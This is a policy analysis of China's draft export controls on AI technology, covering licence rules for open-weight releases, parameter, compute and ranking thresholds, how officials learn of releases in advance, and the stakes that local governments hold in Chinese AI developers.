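| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, app or website | No licence |
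| Provides a lightweight version that runs on users' devices | No licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes its weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No licence |
| Exports a prohibited technology | Not allowed |

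AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad under these rules while Beijing watched transfers of the underlying technology more closely. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when describing the API exclusion, so it might not cover prohibited ones.

The rules are, oddly, stricter for private installation than for publication. A developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on the servers of a single bank in Frankfurt, and MOFCOM could examine the application and refuse it. The developer would need only an automatic licence to release the same model to everyone in the world. Once published, the weights would count as public technology, and the developer could install them at the bank without a licence.

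This rule makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring unpublished Chinese technology, while leaving the open-source industry alone, than as a way to prevent misuse, which would call for the opposite. The trade scholar Cui Fan told Global Times that the catalogue helps to prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. But the ban on malicious-code technology is plainly about misuse, so the ministries seem to have had both concerns.

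The announcement also excludes technology that has already entered the public domain "through open source, academic papers and other means", but it doesn't specify where the technology must have been published. A developer could put its weights on ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese host, and then argue that the copy it later uploads to Hugging Face is already public. MOFCOM would probably reply that a file foreigners can download from ModelScope has already left China, so the developer needed a licence for the first upload. That reply is sensible, but the ministry hasn't published a rule saying so.

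In January 2025 America issued a similar rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Cheung and Wang note that the rule didn't apply to published weights and that the government withdrew it two days before it would have taken effect. As written, the Chinese draft goes further, because it requires a licence to publish weights.

### Counting training operations

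A rough formula gives the number of operations needed to train a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer does about two operations (additions or multiplications) per active parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Only active parameters count, since the rest are idle.

Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

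6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This is about an eighth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The developer could train eight such models and still be just short of it.

For Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, the same 40 trillion tokens would give about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, whereas it trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion. K3 therefore very probably falls below the threshold, though the formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks, often using a lot of computing power. Developers would need to know whether the ministries mean to count that stage and the computing used by other models to produce training data.

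The operations test probably covers few Chinese models now, because their developers are short of chips. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, but it was written for companies with far more computing power. The test could matter more as Chinese developers get more chips or spend more on reinforcement learning.

### Testing Kimi K3 for size and rank

K3 meets the size test because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and the threshold is 2 trillion. Meeting one test is enough, so K3 would be a restricted model if Moonshot were about to publish it under the new catalogue. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) names Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as another model above the threshold. MiniMax's M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, is also above it.

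The size test and the operations test give different answers for K3 because Chinese developers build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. K3 uses about one in 27, which keeps the number of operations low even though the total number of parameters is large. If the ministries meant only the parameters active for each token, K3 would be far below the size threshold. Chan took the figure to mean total parameters, which is the usual way to state a model's size.

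A developer could easily avoid the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The developer might sacrifice little capability, since newer models often outperform older ones of the same size. The threshold is clear and easy to check once the weights are released, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

Whether K3 meets the ranking test depends on the evaluation. When Moonshot launched it in July, K3 came first on a frontend coding leaderboard where developers compared models without knowing which was which. If that leaderboard counts as "mainstream", K3 meets this test as well. An evaluation of hacking or mathematics might give a different result. The definition that Token Runner found doesn't specify a leaderboard. It also matters whether the top ten means ten models or ten developers. If it means ten models, an American company with three or four entries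 could push a Chinese model out of the top ten without that model getting any worse.

### Ranking a model that is not out yet

A model can have a public ranking before its weights are released only if outsiders can use it. K3, M4 and GLM-5.4 reached customers before their weights were due, which gave evaluators time to test them. For models like these, the ranking test could work as intended.

The licence requirement works much less well for a developer that publishes everything at once. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and uploads the weights on the day it announces the model. Neither figure reaches its threshold, and no outsider has ranked the model yet, so the company doesn't need a licence. When the model enters the world's top ten a week later, it is already public technology, and the controls no longer apply to it.

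Officials could close this gap by using the developer's test results, which companies usually have before a launch. Some developers also let a ranking site test a model under a false name before launch. But a private score isn't a public ranking, and a company that wanted to avoid a licence could withhold its scores until launch day. For now, the spokesperson has told exporters to judge for themselves whether they need to register a technology.

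The ranking also changes with time. A restricted model in ninth place might drop to fifteenth within a few months as rivals release new models. Its developer could then publish it without a licence if it was below the other two thresholds. So the test would delay some releases without preventing them, which may suit officials who want defenders to have time to repair their systems.

### A general model with hacking skills

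Under the draft, the ministries would prohibit exports of AI-driven "malicious code generation and mutation" and restrict exports of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems.

A model like K3 has some skill at hacking, as the British and American tests showed, but it can also write ordinary software, summarise contracts and tutor schoolchildren. The ministries could treat such a model in two ways.

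If the hacking items only cover technology built for hacking, a general model would fall under the large-model item. Its developer would get an automatic licence to publish it, however good the model was at hacking. This reading fits the rest of the draft, where the ban on agents covers only those built "specially or mainly" for sensitive uses. It also fits the spokesperson's promise that the vast majority of AI technologies would stay free to export.

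If the items cover any system with the relevant skill, officials could treat a strong general model as a prohibited technology. The ministry's summary of the malicious-code item doesn't include the "specially or mainly" limit. But almost any capable coding model can write some malicious code, so applying the item consistently without that limit would prohibit most of the models Beijing is trying to promote.

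Officials are more likely to use the narrower reading in everyday cases. But they might well apply the broader one to a model that frightens them, especially if its developer had fine-tuned it for cyberattacks or advertised its skill at them. The broader reading would be a stronger obstacle than the large-model item, because a company can't get any licence, automatic or not, for a prohibited technology.

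AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is only restricted, and the spokesperson offered automatic licensing for open-sourcing AI technologies in general, without an exception for it. A company could apparently publish a powerful tool for finding software flaws with very little review, although Huang Li's list would have kept it closed. Banks and power companies could use the tool to repair their systems, which is a reason to allow it, but attackers could use it too.

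### Whether MOFCOM could refuse an automatic licence

The spokesperson described the licence for open releases as 即报即出, roughly "file and it goes". In the WTO's import licensing rules, "automatic" means that officials approve every application. If MOFCOM uses "automatic" the same way, the licence for an open-weight release does little more than confirm the filing, and refusing one would break the ministry's own rule.

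Approval may not be quite so automatic. The spokesperson said the measures would "basically" achieve this speed, which leaves room for exceptions. Yicai Global wrote in *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) that open-source exports "could qualify" for easier treatment, which suggests that someone decides whether they do. The spokesperson gave no list of conditions, no deadline for a reply and no grounds for refusing a developer.

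Even a licence that officials always grant gives them some power, because a developer has to apply and wait for an answer before it can legally publish. An official could ask for more documents, question whether the model contains core data, or move the application to the ordinary procedure. A month's delay would do real damage to a company racing its rivals.

But the draft would make a refusal embarrassing. The ministries promised easy licensing to reassure developers and foreign users, and one well-known refusal would undo much of that reassurance. MOFCOM would probably want a clear reason to treat the model as an exception, such as evidence that it could attack power grids. It could more easily delay the licence quietly, or persuade the developer not to apply, than refuse it.

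### Powers outside the catalogue

MOFCOM has a second set of controls under the Export Control Law. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains that this law applies alongside the catalogue and covers goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. The two systems partly overlap. The lawyers also report that regulators have examined core AI technology more closely since 2025, looking at more than changes of ownership.

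Article 12 of the Export Control Law may be the most useful provision for an official who wants to stop a particular model. It applies to technologies that aren't on any control list. If the authorities notify a company that its technology might endanger national security, the company must apply for a licence, and Announcement 48's promise of automatic licensing doesn't cover that licence. Officials would not need to publish a new list or show that the model meets a threshold. They would only have to know about the model and send the notice before the company uploads it.

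Announcement 48 is based on different laws, the Foreign Trade Law and the 2002 regulations, so it is not evidence that MOFCOM plans to use Article 12 on open-weight models. But it does make the gaps in the draft less important than they look. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters and no public ranking could fall outside the catalogue, and the ministry could still restrict it.

Officials could also change the catalogue itself, as they did in 2020. They could tighten it by removing the special treatment for open-source releases, lowering a threshold or moving the largest models to the prohibited list. The spokesperson said that the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops, though the example given was the removal of outdated technologies.

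### Penalties

A company that exports a restricted technology without approval can be fined one to five times its illegal income, according to Clifford Chance. If it has a licence but exceeds the licence's terms, the fine is one to three times that income. Breaking the rules may also lead to criminal liability.

A fine based on income suits the sale of a patent better than an open-weight release. A company that sells a restricted technology for $10 million without permission could owe up to $50 million on top of any other penalty. If it gives its weights away, it has no direct income to multiply. Officials could argue that indirect earnings, such as Moonshot's share of what other providers earn from K3, count as illegal income. But most of that money would come in after the release, and a court or ministry would have to decide how much of it came from the unlawful export.

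A founder is therefore likely to worry more about prosecution than about the fine. Making leaks an offence under the national security law, as officials suggested in July, would give employees a similar worry. Neither penalty would bring back weights that had been released, so both can work only by deterring people from uploading them.

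## What officials learn before a release

MOFCOM can refuse a licence, or send a notice under Article 12 of the Export Control Law, only for a model it has heard about. Officials might hear of one from a regulatory filing, a Party member on the developer's staff, a state shareholder, a meeting, a testing laboratory or, since October 2026, a register that MOFCOM keeps. Finding out that a model is coming is much easier than finding out in time whether it is dangerous.

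### Service filing

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the interim measures that are China's main regulation on generative AI. The measures require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice means almost any general chatbot. The CAC had completed 346 of these filings by the end of March 2025.

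A filing gives officials a close look at a product. The developer describes its training data and submits test results, and officials may test the model with their own questions. The process often takes months, so the CAC usually has plenty of notice of a new company's first chatbot.

But officials learn mainly what the chatbot will write. The technical standard behind the filing lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", and others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A developer can meet the standard without disclosing whether its model can break into a bank's network.

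The measures also don't cover every release, because they apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer that uploads its weights to Hugging Face and runs no chatbot in China has nothing to file. An upload to ModelScope is harder to classify because people in China can download the file. Still, the weights don't provide a service until somebody runs them, and a company that built a public chatbot on them would have to file for its own service.

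This gap matters less for the best-known developers, because they all run chatbots in China and the CAC already knows them. But the CAC may not see each new model before its release. Under the standard, a provider should repeat its own security assessment after an important update, but it can keep the results internal. Developers must also file the algorithm behind a service, but they have ten working days after launch. A company that added a new model to its chatbot and uploaded the weights on the same day could therefore file on time two weeks after the weights became public.

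The 2023 measures also let inspectors require providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give technical help. An inspector who already suspected something could use this power to learn a good deal about an unreleased model, if the developer accepted that an inspection of its service covered that model.

### Party cells and special management shares

A Party cell, the Communist Party's organisation inside a company, could in principle give officials the earliest warning. An engineer who belongs to one may know about a training run months before anyone outside the company. The Party's constitution calls for an organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and China's Company Law obliges companies to let it operate.

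Alibaba and ByteDance have long had Party committees. Whether DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have Party organizations is much less clear. All four recruit heavily from leading Chinese universities, where Party membership is common, so each very probably employs at least three members, the number at which Party rules require a cell. A cell at each company is therefore likely, but this is an inference, and there is no known public account of a cell at any of the four reviewing a model or reporting a planned release.

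Even an active Party cell might not give MOFCOM much warning of a release. Company cells usually answer to a district or industry Party committee, which deals with recruitment, study sessions and political loyalty. Someone on that committee would have to recognise that a planned upload mattered and tell the right ministry.

The Ministry of State Security could get information more directly by asking an employee, since the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Outsiders can't tell how often it does this, if at all, so estimates of what Beijing knows may well be too low.

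Special management shares, or golden shares, give the state a seat on a company's board. In 2021 a state-backed company with links to the CAC took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A similar investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both holdings are in businesses that distribute news and video. A director of Alibaba's media subsidiary wouldn't normally see the release plans for the Qwen models.

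No golden share is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax. This is better evidence of absence than the lack of public information about Party cells, because shareholdings leave records. The ByteDance stake came to light through China's company register, and companies that list in Hong Kong, as MiniMax and Z.ai have, must describe large shareholders and special rights in their prospectuses. Local governments hold ordinary stakes in some developers, but those stakes don't by themselves give them a veto or let them see unreleased models.

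Officials may get more technical information from stock-exchange rules than from golden shares. A Shanghai Stock Exchange guideline covers AI model developers that want to list before they have much revenue. They must show that they lead their field by disclosing their models' size, performance, robustness and safety, and their rankings in major evaluations over the past year. Regulators therefore get a detailed account of a company's existing models, but learn little about the one it is about to release.

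### Meetings with regulators

Officials probably learned more about future models from MOFCOM's talks with developers in the summer of 2026 than from any of these channels, since the participants discussed some unreleased models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from an American research institute, described proposals for simple licensing of weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

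Officials who want to draw such a line have to ask developers how large and capable their next models will be. They seem to have done something like this. Two lawyers from the Beijing office of the firm Dacheng, who had joined the discussions, spoke to Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The lawyers said that the technical limits for some AI items had kept changing over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

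The companies had an interest in the rule they were being consulted about, though. A developer that wanted a high threshold had reason to play down its next model, while one that wanted subsidies had reason to exaggerate it. Officials can compare the companies' accounts, but they would still be relying on the companies' own descriptions of their models.

Officials also hear most from the companies they invite. News of the talks broke about a week before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Moonshot was not among the companies named. It may still have attended, since the reports named companies only as examples.

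### What Beijing knew about R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. On the same day, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the draft annual government work report. The timing alone does not show that the government knew about the release in advance or chose the date.

The meeting shows that central officials had noticed DeepSeek before R1 made it famous, since they had to choose and invite Liang beforehand. The company's previous model, V3, had attracted attention in December. But the meeting was about the work report, and people from education, culture, health and sport also attended. There is no public evidence that Liang told officials about R1 in advance. If he first mentioned it at the meeting, it was too late to affect the release, because the weights came out that day.

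Officials could have learned from public information that R1 was coming. On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek put a preview called R1-Lite-Preview on its website and promised to open-source the full model. Anyone who followed the company had two months' notice, but no release date and no way to test the finished model.

The importance of DeepSeek's R1 wasn't immediately obvious even after its release. Investors could download the weights and read the technical report as soon as the model came out, but Nvidia's shares didn't fall 17% until a week later, on 27 January. A few officials in Beijing may have recognised R1's importance sooner, but it seems unlikely that the government as a whole had done so before the release.

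Before R1's release, Beijing very probably knew of DeepSeek and could easily have known that a model was coming, but it probably didn't know how much the model would matter. That ignorance would be harder to excuse now, because DeepSeek has had the government's attention since Xi Jinping met Liang and other entrepreneurs in February 2025.

More recent releases have also come with public warning, because developers like to advertise.

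| Model | Preview or launch | Weights released | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 61 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Not yet, as of 5 December | At least 12 days |
| MiniMax M4 | 3 December 2026 | Due some weeks after launch | Some weeks |

Programmers sometimes get earlier hints, when a developer adds support for an unannounced model to public software. But a developer doesn't have to give any warning. In March 2025 DeepSeek uploaded an improved version of V3 to Hugging Face before announcing it, with an empty description page. A company that worried about being stopped could release a much stronger model the same way.

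### State laboratories and testing bodies

China has institutions that could tell officials what a model can do. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests of leading models for hacking, biological and other dangerous skills. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also evaluates AI systems.

Their published work mostly concerns models that anyone can already use. They could warn officials before a release only if the developer shared the model early, and neither the 2023 measures nor MOFCOM's Announcement 48 requires developers to do so routinely. A developer may still share one early, perhaps to earn goodwill or get free testing, and the public might never hear about it.

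Some officials may already know Z.ai's GLM-5.4 well, although its weights aren't public yet. They do if a state body is carrying out the safety assessment that API customers are waiting for. If Z.ai is doing the assessment alone, officials may know little more about the model than its subscribers do.

Yuyuan Tantian made the broader claim that research institutes and even government departments can now check models for safety problems, because this takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train a top model. This is true and important, since China's chip shortage wouldn't stop officials from testing a single model. But the account was partly describing the detailed checks that outsiders can do once the weights are open. Before then, a government department can do this work only if the developer hands over the weights.

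### Registration before export

Announcement 48 gave MOFCOM its first formal way to learn about some open-weight releases in advance. The licence requirements are still in draft, but the announcement's registration rule has applied since 16 October 2026. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register each export of a listed technology in MOFCOM's online system beforehand. They must also register exports that have started but not finished.

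The ministry's spokesperson said in answers published by CCTV News that the purpose was to learn about demand for these exports and guard against risks. Yuyuan Tantian emphasized timing more, writing that the ministry wanted to understand this demand in advance. The account also described the wider system as a means of "targeted interception" that regulators could use to identify and cut off transfers that might endanger national security.

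MOFCOM lists four cases in which an exporter must register:

- The exporter transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses a technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller changes to a foreign one.
- MOFCOM has expressly required registration, for example by sending a notice.

An open-weight release best fits the second case, since developers publish the weights under a licence that lets people in other countries use them. Under the fourth, MOFCOM can settle any doubt by telling a developer to register, but only if it already knows that the developer has something to release.

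The form suits an ordinary business deal much better. The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, name the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the export's value. It may list several technologies in one entry if they all go to the same recipient at once, but otherwise it should normally make separate entries.

Suppose Moonshot registered a licence for an American cloud company to sell access to K3. It could fill in every field, with the company as the recipient, the United States as the country, commercial hosting as the use, and a share of the expected revenue as the price. For the public download of the same model, the recipient could be anyone with an internet connection, in any country and for any use, and the price is zero. Read literally, the rule on separate entries would require Moonshot to register each person who downloads the files, which is impossible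 before the release and nearly impossible afterwards.

MOFCOM can get around this by accepting "the public" or the name of a host as the recipient. But the entry would then give officials little more than the model's name, a technical description and the developer's intention to publish it. The main items MOFCOM lists don't include test results, so officials wouldn't learn from the entry whether the model could attack a power grid unless the developer mentioned it under "use".

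The main text of the announcement doesn't specify how long before an export the developer must register, or require it to wait for a reply. A developer could apparently register and upload the weights on the same day. The developer also decides whether its model is on the list. The draft restricts any model trained on "important data", a sensitive class below core data, whatever the model's size. Only the developer's staff know what a small model was trained on, so only they can tell whether that rule covers it.

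The automatic licence due to replace registration should give officials somewhat better notice, because MOFCOM would at least have the application before the weights left China.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days of the 16 October announcement. Yuyuan Tantian posted about them on the evening of 22 October, according to Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

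MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The company had completed the procedures needed to open-source and license abroad certain models, some already released and others expected to be (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). The notice was voluntary (东方财富网, *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续*, 2026), so MiniMax evidently thought its investors would welcome the news.

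The evidence that DeepSeek registered is weaker. DeepSeek isn't listed, so it had no exchange notice to publish, and neither company immediately answered reporters' questions, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The claim therefore comes from a state-affiliated account that was trying to calm fears of a Chinese ban. The claim is probably right, because the people running the account are well placed to know and MiniMax's notice confirms what the account said about MiniMax. But it doesn't show which models DeepSeek registered, or whether DeepSeek registered them before release.

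The Chinese post says that the two companies completed registration and then completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's headline is too strong in calling the registrations an "approval", as is Stan's translation in saying that the companies obtained "rights". The post doesn't suggest that officials examined the models and found them safe. At most six days passed between the announcement and the post, so officials can't have examined much unless they had started earlier.

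MiniMax's mention of future models shows that MOFCOM learns about releases ahead of time. M4 may have been one of those models. MiniMax launched it on 3 December, 41 days after the notice, and it is above the draft's size threshold. If the October registration included M4, the ministry knew about it roughly six weeks before the public did, and will have known for even longer by the time the weights come out. If not, MiniMax must register M4 before publishing the weights.

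More oddly, MiniMax registered models it had already released, even though the draft excludes technology that is already public. The company may still have been negotiating overseas licences for them, or may have preferred to register more than it had to. A founder of a smaller AI company told 财联社 (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026) that companies like theirs had long had to guess where the limits lay, so they had been cautious abroad. The founder expected other open-source developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax's example.

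Developers that register more than the rule requires would give MOFCOM more information. Companies that need to reassure investors and keep foreign customers are the most likely to do this. A small team that only planned to upload a model would have less reason to register, and the announcement itself sets no penalty for not registering.

### Whether officials could test a model in time

Until October 2026, no rule required developers to tell the Chinese government before they published a model's weights, though officials could learn a lot informally. Developers of the largest models must now give notice, and officials are unlikely to be surprised by a flagship release from DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax. They could still easily be surprised by a model below the thresholds, by an unknown developer, or by how capable an expected model turns out to be.

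K3 gives some idea of how quickly a prepared team can test a model. The British and American testing institutes published a preliminary assessment of its hacking skills before the weights came out. If they had no access before the launch, they did this in eleven days or less. Most of the work in such a test is building the simulated networks and collecting the software flaws, so a laboratory can test a new model quickly only if it already has these ready.

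An API test can also miss some of the danger, because filters may block some answers and testers can't retrain the model. Officials need to test the weights themselves, or see results from someone who has, to find out what the weights would make possible.

Officials can probably learn about a model fastest from its developer. DeepSeek's new policy, for example, should produce unfiltered test results for every model meant for download and a written case on the risks of the strongest ones. An official who knew about these documents could ask for them and read them in a day. The official would have to trust DeepSeek's tests or have a state laboratory repeat the most worrying ones, but would already know what to look for.

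Officials also have to decide which models to scrutinize, and size, computing power and general rank are poor guides to whether a model can hack. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that numerical thresholds let the government aim its "limited administrative resources" at the real risks. But MOFCOM could spend its time on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with ordinary hacking skills while a smaller one, fine-tuned to attack networks, went online without an entry in the register. The CAC might be very familiar with a chatbot from the smaller model's developer but have no reason to mention it to MOFCOM.

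## City and provincial governments with a stake in AI developers

The officials who know a Chinese AI developer best often work for the city where it is based. The city may have helped the developer find offices, paid part of its computing bills or bought its shares, so these officials could lose out if Beijing stopped a release. They also handle some of the paperwork for technology exports. Chinese cities have sometimes shielded local businesses from national rules, and they might try to shield a model release too.

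### Growth and promotion

The Communist Party appoints local leaders, so a mayor has to please superiors more than residents. In the 2000s, many economists came to believe that the Party promoted the leaders whose economies grew fastest, which would give every local leader a reason to compete for companies.

The best-known evidence is *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou. They followed 254 Party secretaries and governors in 28 provinces from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether each was promoted, stayed at the same level or left office. They related these outcomes to growth using an ordered probit, a statistical model for ranked outcomes, and controlled for factors such as age and education. When a province's average growth under a leader was one standard deviation higher, the leader's chance of promotion was about a third above average and the chance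 of losing office about 30% below average. Average growth over several years under a leader mattered more than growth in the latest year.

Later research has weakened this conclusion. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no sign that fast growth helped members of the Party's Central Committee rise in rank between 1982 and 2002, though ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected did help. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that growth helped provincial leaders mainly if they had connections at the top. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered more at lower levels of government than at higher ones.

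If Landry and colleagues are right, the officials with the strongest career reasons to protect a developer work in city districts and have little power to resist the central government. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai have far more power, but they already sit on the Politburo, and one successful startup is unlikely to decide their careers.

Local governments also want AI companies for financial reasons. They keep half of value-added tax and 40% of corporate income tax, though an unprofitable developer pays little income tax. Z.ai, for example, lost about $408 million in 2024. For now, a city gains more from the jobs a developer creates, the suppliers it attracts and any shares the city owns in it.

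City and provincial governments compete in AI, whatever their exact motives. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local projects always seemed to involve the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province needed to develop these industries.

### How Hangzhou won part of Z.ai

Z.ai is a Beijing company, but Hangzhou has worked hard to get a share of it. A local newspaper account, *一家企业带动十余家伙伴落子* (沈, 2026), describes how officials at a state investment company in Hangzhou's Shangcheng district studied the leading startups in 2024, when Chinese model developers were struggling to raise money, and chose Z.ai. They liked its links with Tsinghua University and its early revenue. In January 2025 the district's company and a city fund signed an agreement with Z.ai, which set up its regional headquarters in Shangcheng.

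The city then helped Z.ai find customers. Z.ai's Zhejiang team grew from 30 or 40 people to nearly 100 and won orders worth tens of millions of yuan. Hangzhou's state-owned construction group worked with Z.ai on models that count bus passengers, predict flooding and spot road damage. More than ten Z.ai suppliers and customers also moved to the district. In October 2026, Z.ai and a Shangcheng state fund helped found a 1-billion-yuan venture fund, 东方财富网 reported.

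Deals like this are common enough that the central government has tried to limit them. In January 2025, the month Hangzhou signed with Z.ai, the State Council told local governments not to set up investment funds to attract business. Hangzhou was using existing funds, so it didn't necessarily break the rule. But the timing suggests that such guidance does little to change what city governments want.

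By June 2026 Z.ai's shares had risen almost twentyfold since its Hong Kong listing in January, and the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion. Hangzhou's two funds had invested about 450 million yuan. Ignoring any shares Z.ai issued after the listing, their stake was worth about HK$17 billion, more than 30 times what they paid. Chinese law bars shareholders who invested before a listing from selling for twelve months afterwards, so until January 2027 the funds cannot sell to avoid losses if the share price falls, for example because of a dispute with regulators.

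### Local state money in Z.ai and MiniMax

Hangzhou had plenty of competition. The table lists the main funds with local state money that invested in Z.ai before its listing.

| Home of the fund | Invested (million yuan) | Rounds completed | Share before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | December 2024 | 3.90% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | December 2024 | 2.05% |
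| Zhuhai | 500 | May 2025 | 2.05% |
| Pudong, Shanghai | 500 | May 2025 | 2.05% |
| City of Beijing | 400 | November 2024, May 2025 | 1.98% |
| Hangzhou and its Shangcheng district | 450 | May 2025 | 1.85% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | December 2024 | 1.23% |
| Chengdu | 300 | May 2025 | 1.23% |

These funds supplied 3.9 billion yuan, nearly half of the 8.4 billion that Z.ai raised from investors before going public. Some of that money was private. In the Tianjin fund, for example, district-owned companies put up two-thirds of the capital, and a private firm manages the fund. Even so, Z.ai would have had great trouble financing its recent models without local governments.

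Together the local funds held about 16% of Z.ai before it listed and 15% afterwards. After the listing, the founders and the staff shareholding vehicles they control held about 30%, and each local fund held less than 4%. The investors' rights to information and to nominate directors ended when the company listed in January 2026. So the funds can't veto a release, and they no longer have any special right to be told about one.

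Z.ai has also opened subsidiaries in Tianjin, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Local funds in China often ask a company to bring business to their area in return for an investment, which probably explains at least some of these.

Beijing's city government has a further interest in the company through JSC International, which is backed by four of the city's industrial and investment funds and bought shares in the listing. When JSC became free to sell in July 2026, it said it was willing to keep its shares, according to 罗 (2026), *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有*. The city government had already presented the listing as its own victory, writing in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) that the listing "firmly establishes Beijing at the forefront" of the global race in large models.

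MiniMax is different, because Shanghai's government has little say in it as a shareholder. Before the company listed, its largest outside shareholder was Alibaba, with 13.7%, and companies belonging to the founders of the game developer miHoYo held another 6.4%. A few funds from Shanghai, Suzhou, Hefei and elsewhere also held shares, but those with visible links to local governments held only small stakes. For instance, a fund connected to Anhui province's state transport company held 0.08%. MiniMax's two founders had about 31% of the shares and more than 80% of the votes on most matters, because their shares carried ten votes each.

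### DeepSeek's new investors

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026 and has since raised more than any other Chinese AI startup. Its second round brought in 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27% of the round, up from 2% of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information.

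Company records in November showed who had invested in the partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Tencent and the battery maker CATL have the largest shares of the partnership, at 9.6% each. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, both state-controlled, have 7.7% each, and China Telecom has 2.9%.

If state investors hold 27% of the partnership, their indirect share of DeepSeek from this round is less than 5%. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郭, 2026) reports that they also have no votes. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership. The first round worked the same way, except that a national AI fund invested about 1 billion yuan outside the partnership.

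Local governments are almost absent from the list. No Hangzhou city fund appears on it by name, though the city may have money in one of the private funds. The clearest local government connection is to Hebei, a province hundreds of miles from Hangzhou, through a fund set up with the steel company HBIS. That fund holds 1.4% of the partnership, or about 0.25% of DeepSeek.

DeepSeek could choose its investors. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that most investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate, and that the company gave them little information about itself. One state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't let it invest through the deal's structure. DeepSeek would probably also have refused a city's request for a board seat or advance notice of a release.

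The amount of state money in a developer is a poor guide to how much control the state has over it. DeepSeek raised around 28 billion yuan from state investors in one round, seven times what local funds put into Z.ai, but those investors received no voting rights.

### Computing vouchers and support for open source

Cities also help developers that they don't own. Many issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting AI chips.

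| City | Announced budget for computing vouchers |
|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Up to 250 million yuan a year (2024) |
| Beijing's E-Town development zone | 100 million yuan a year (2024) |
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan (2025) |
| Shenzhen | Up to 500 million yuan a year, for training models (2024) |

Shanghai offered a further 400 million yuan in vouchers for using models and buying training data. In line with national policy, the four cities' AI plans also promise to support open-source projects and communities, but these promises are usually vaguer than the voucher offers.

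These sums matter a great deal to a startup with 20 employees but almost nothing to DeepSeek now, since Hangzhou's annual voucher budget is about 0.2% of what the company raised in its second round. A city's threat to withhold vouchers would mostly frighten developers whose models don't worry the central government.

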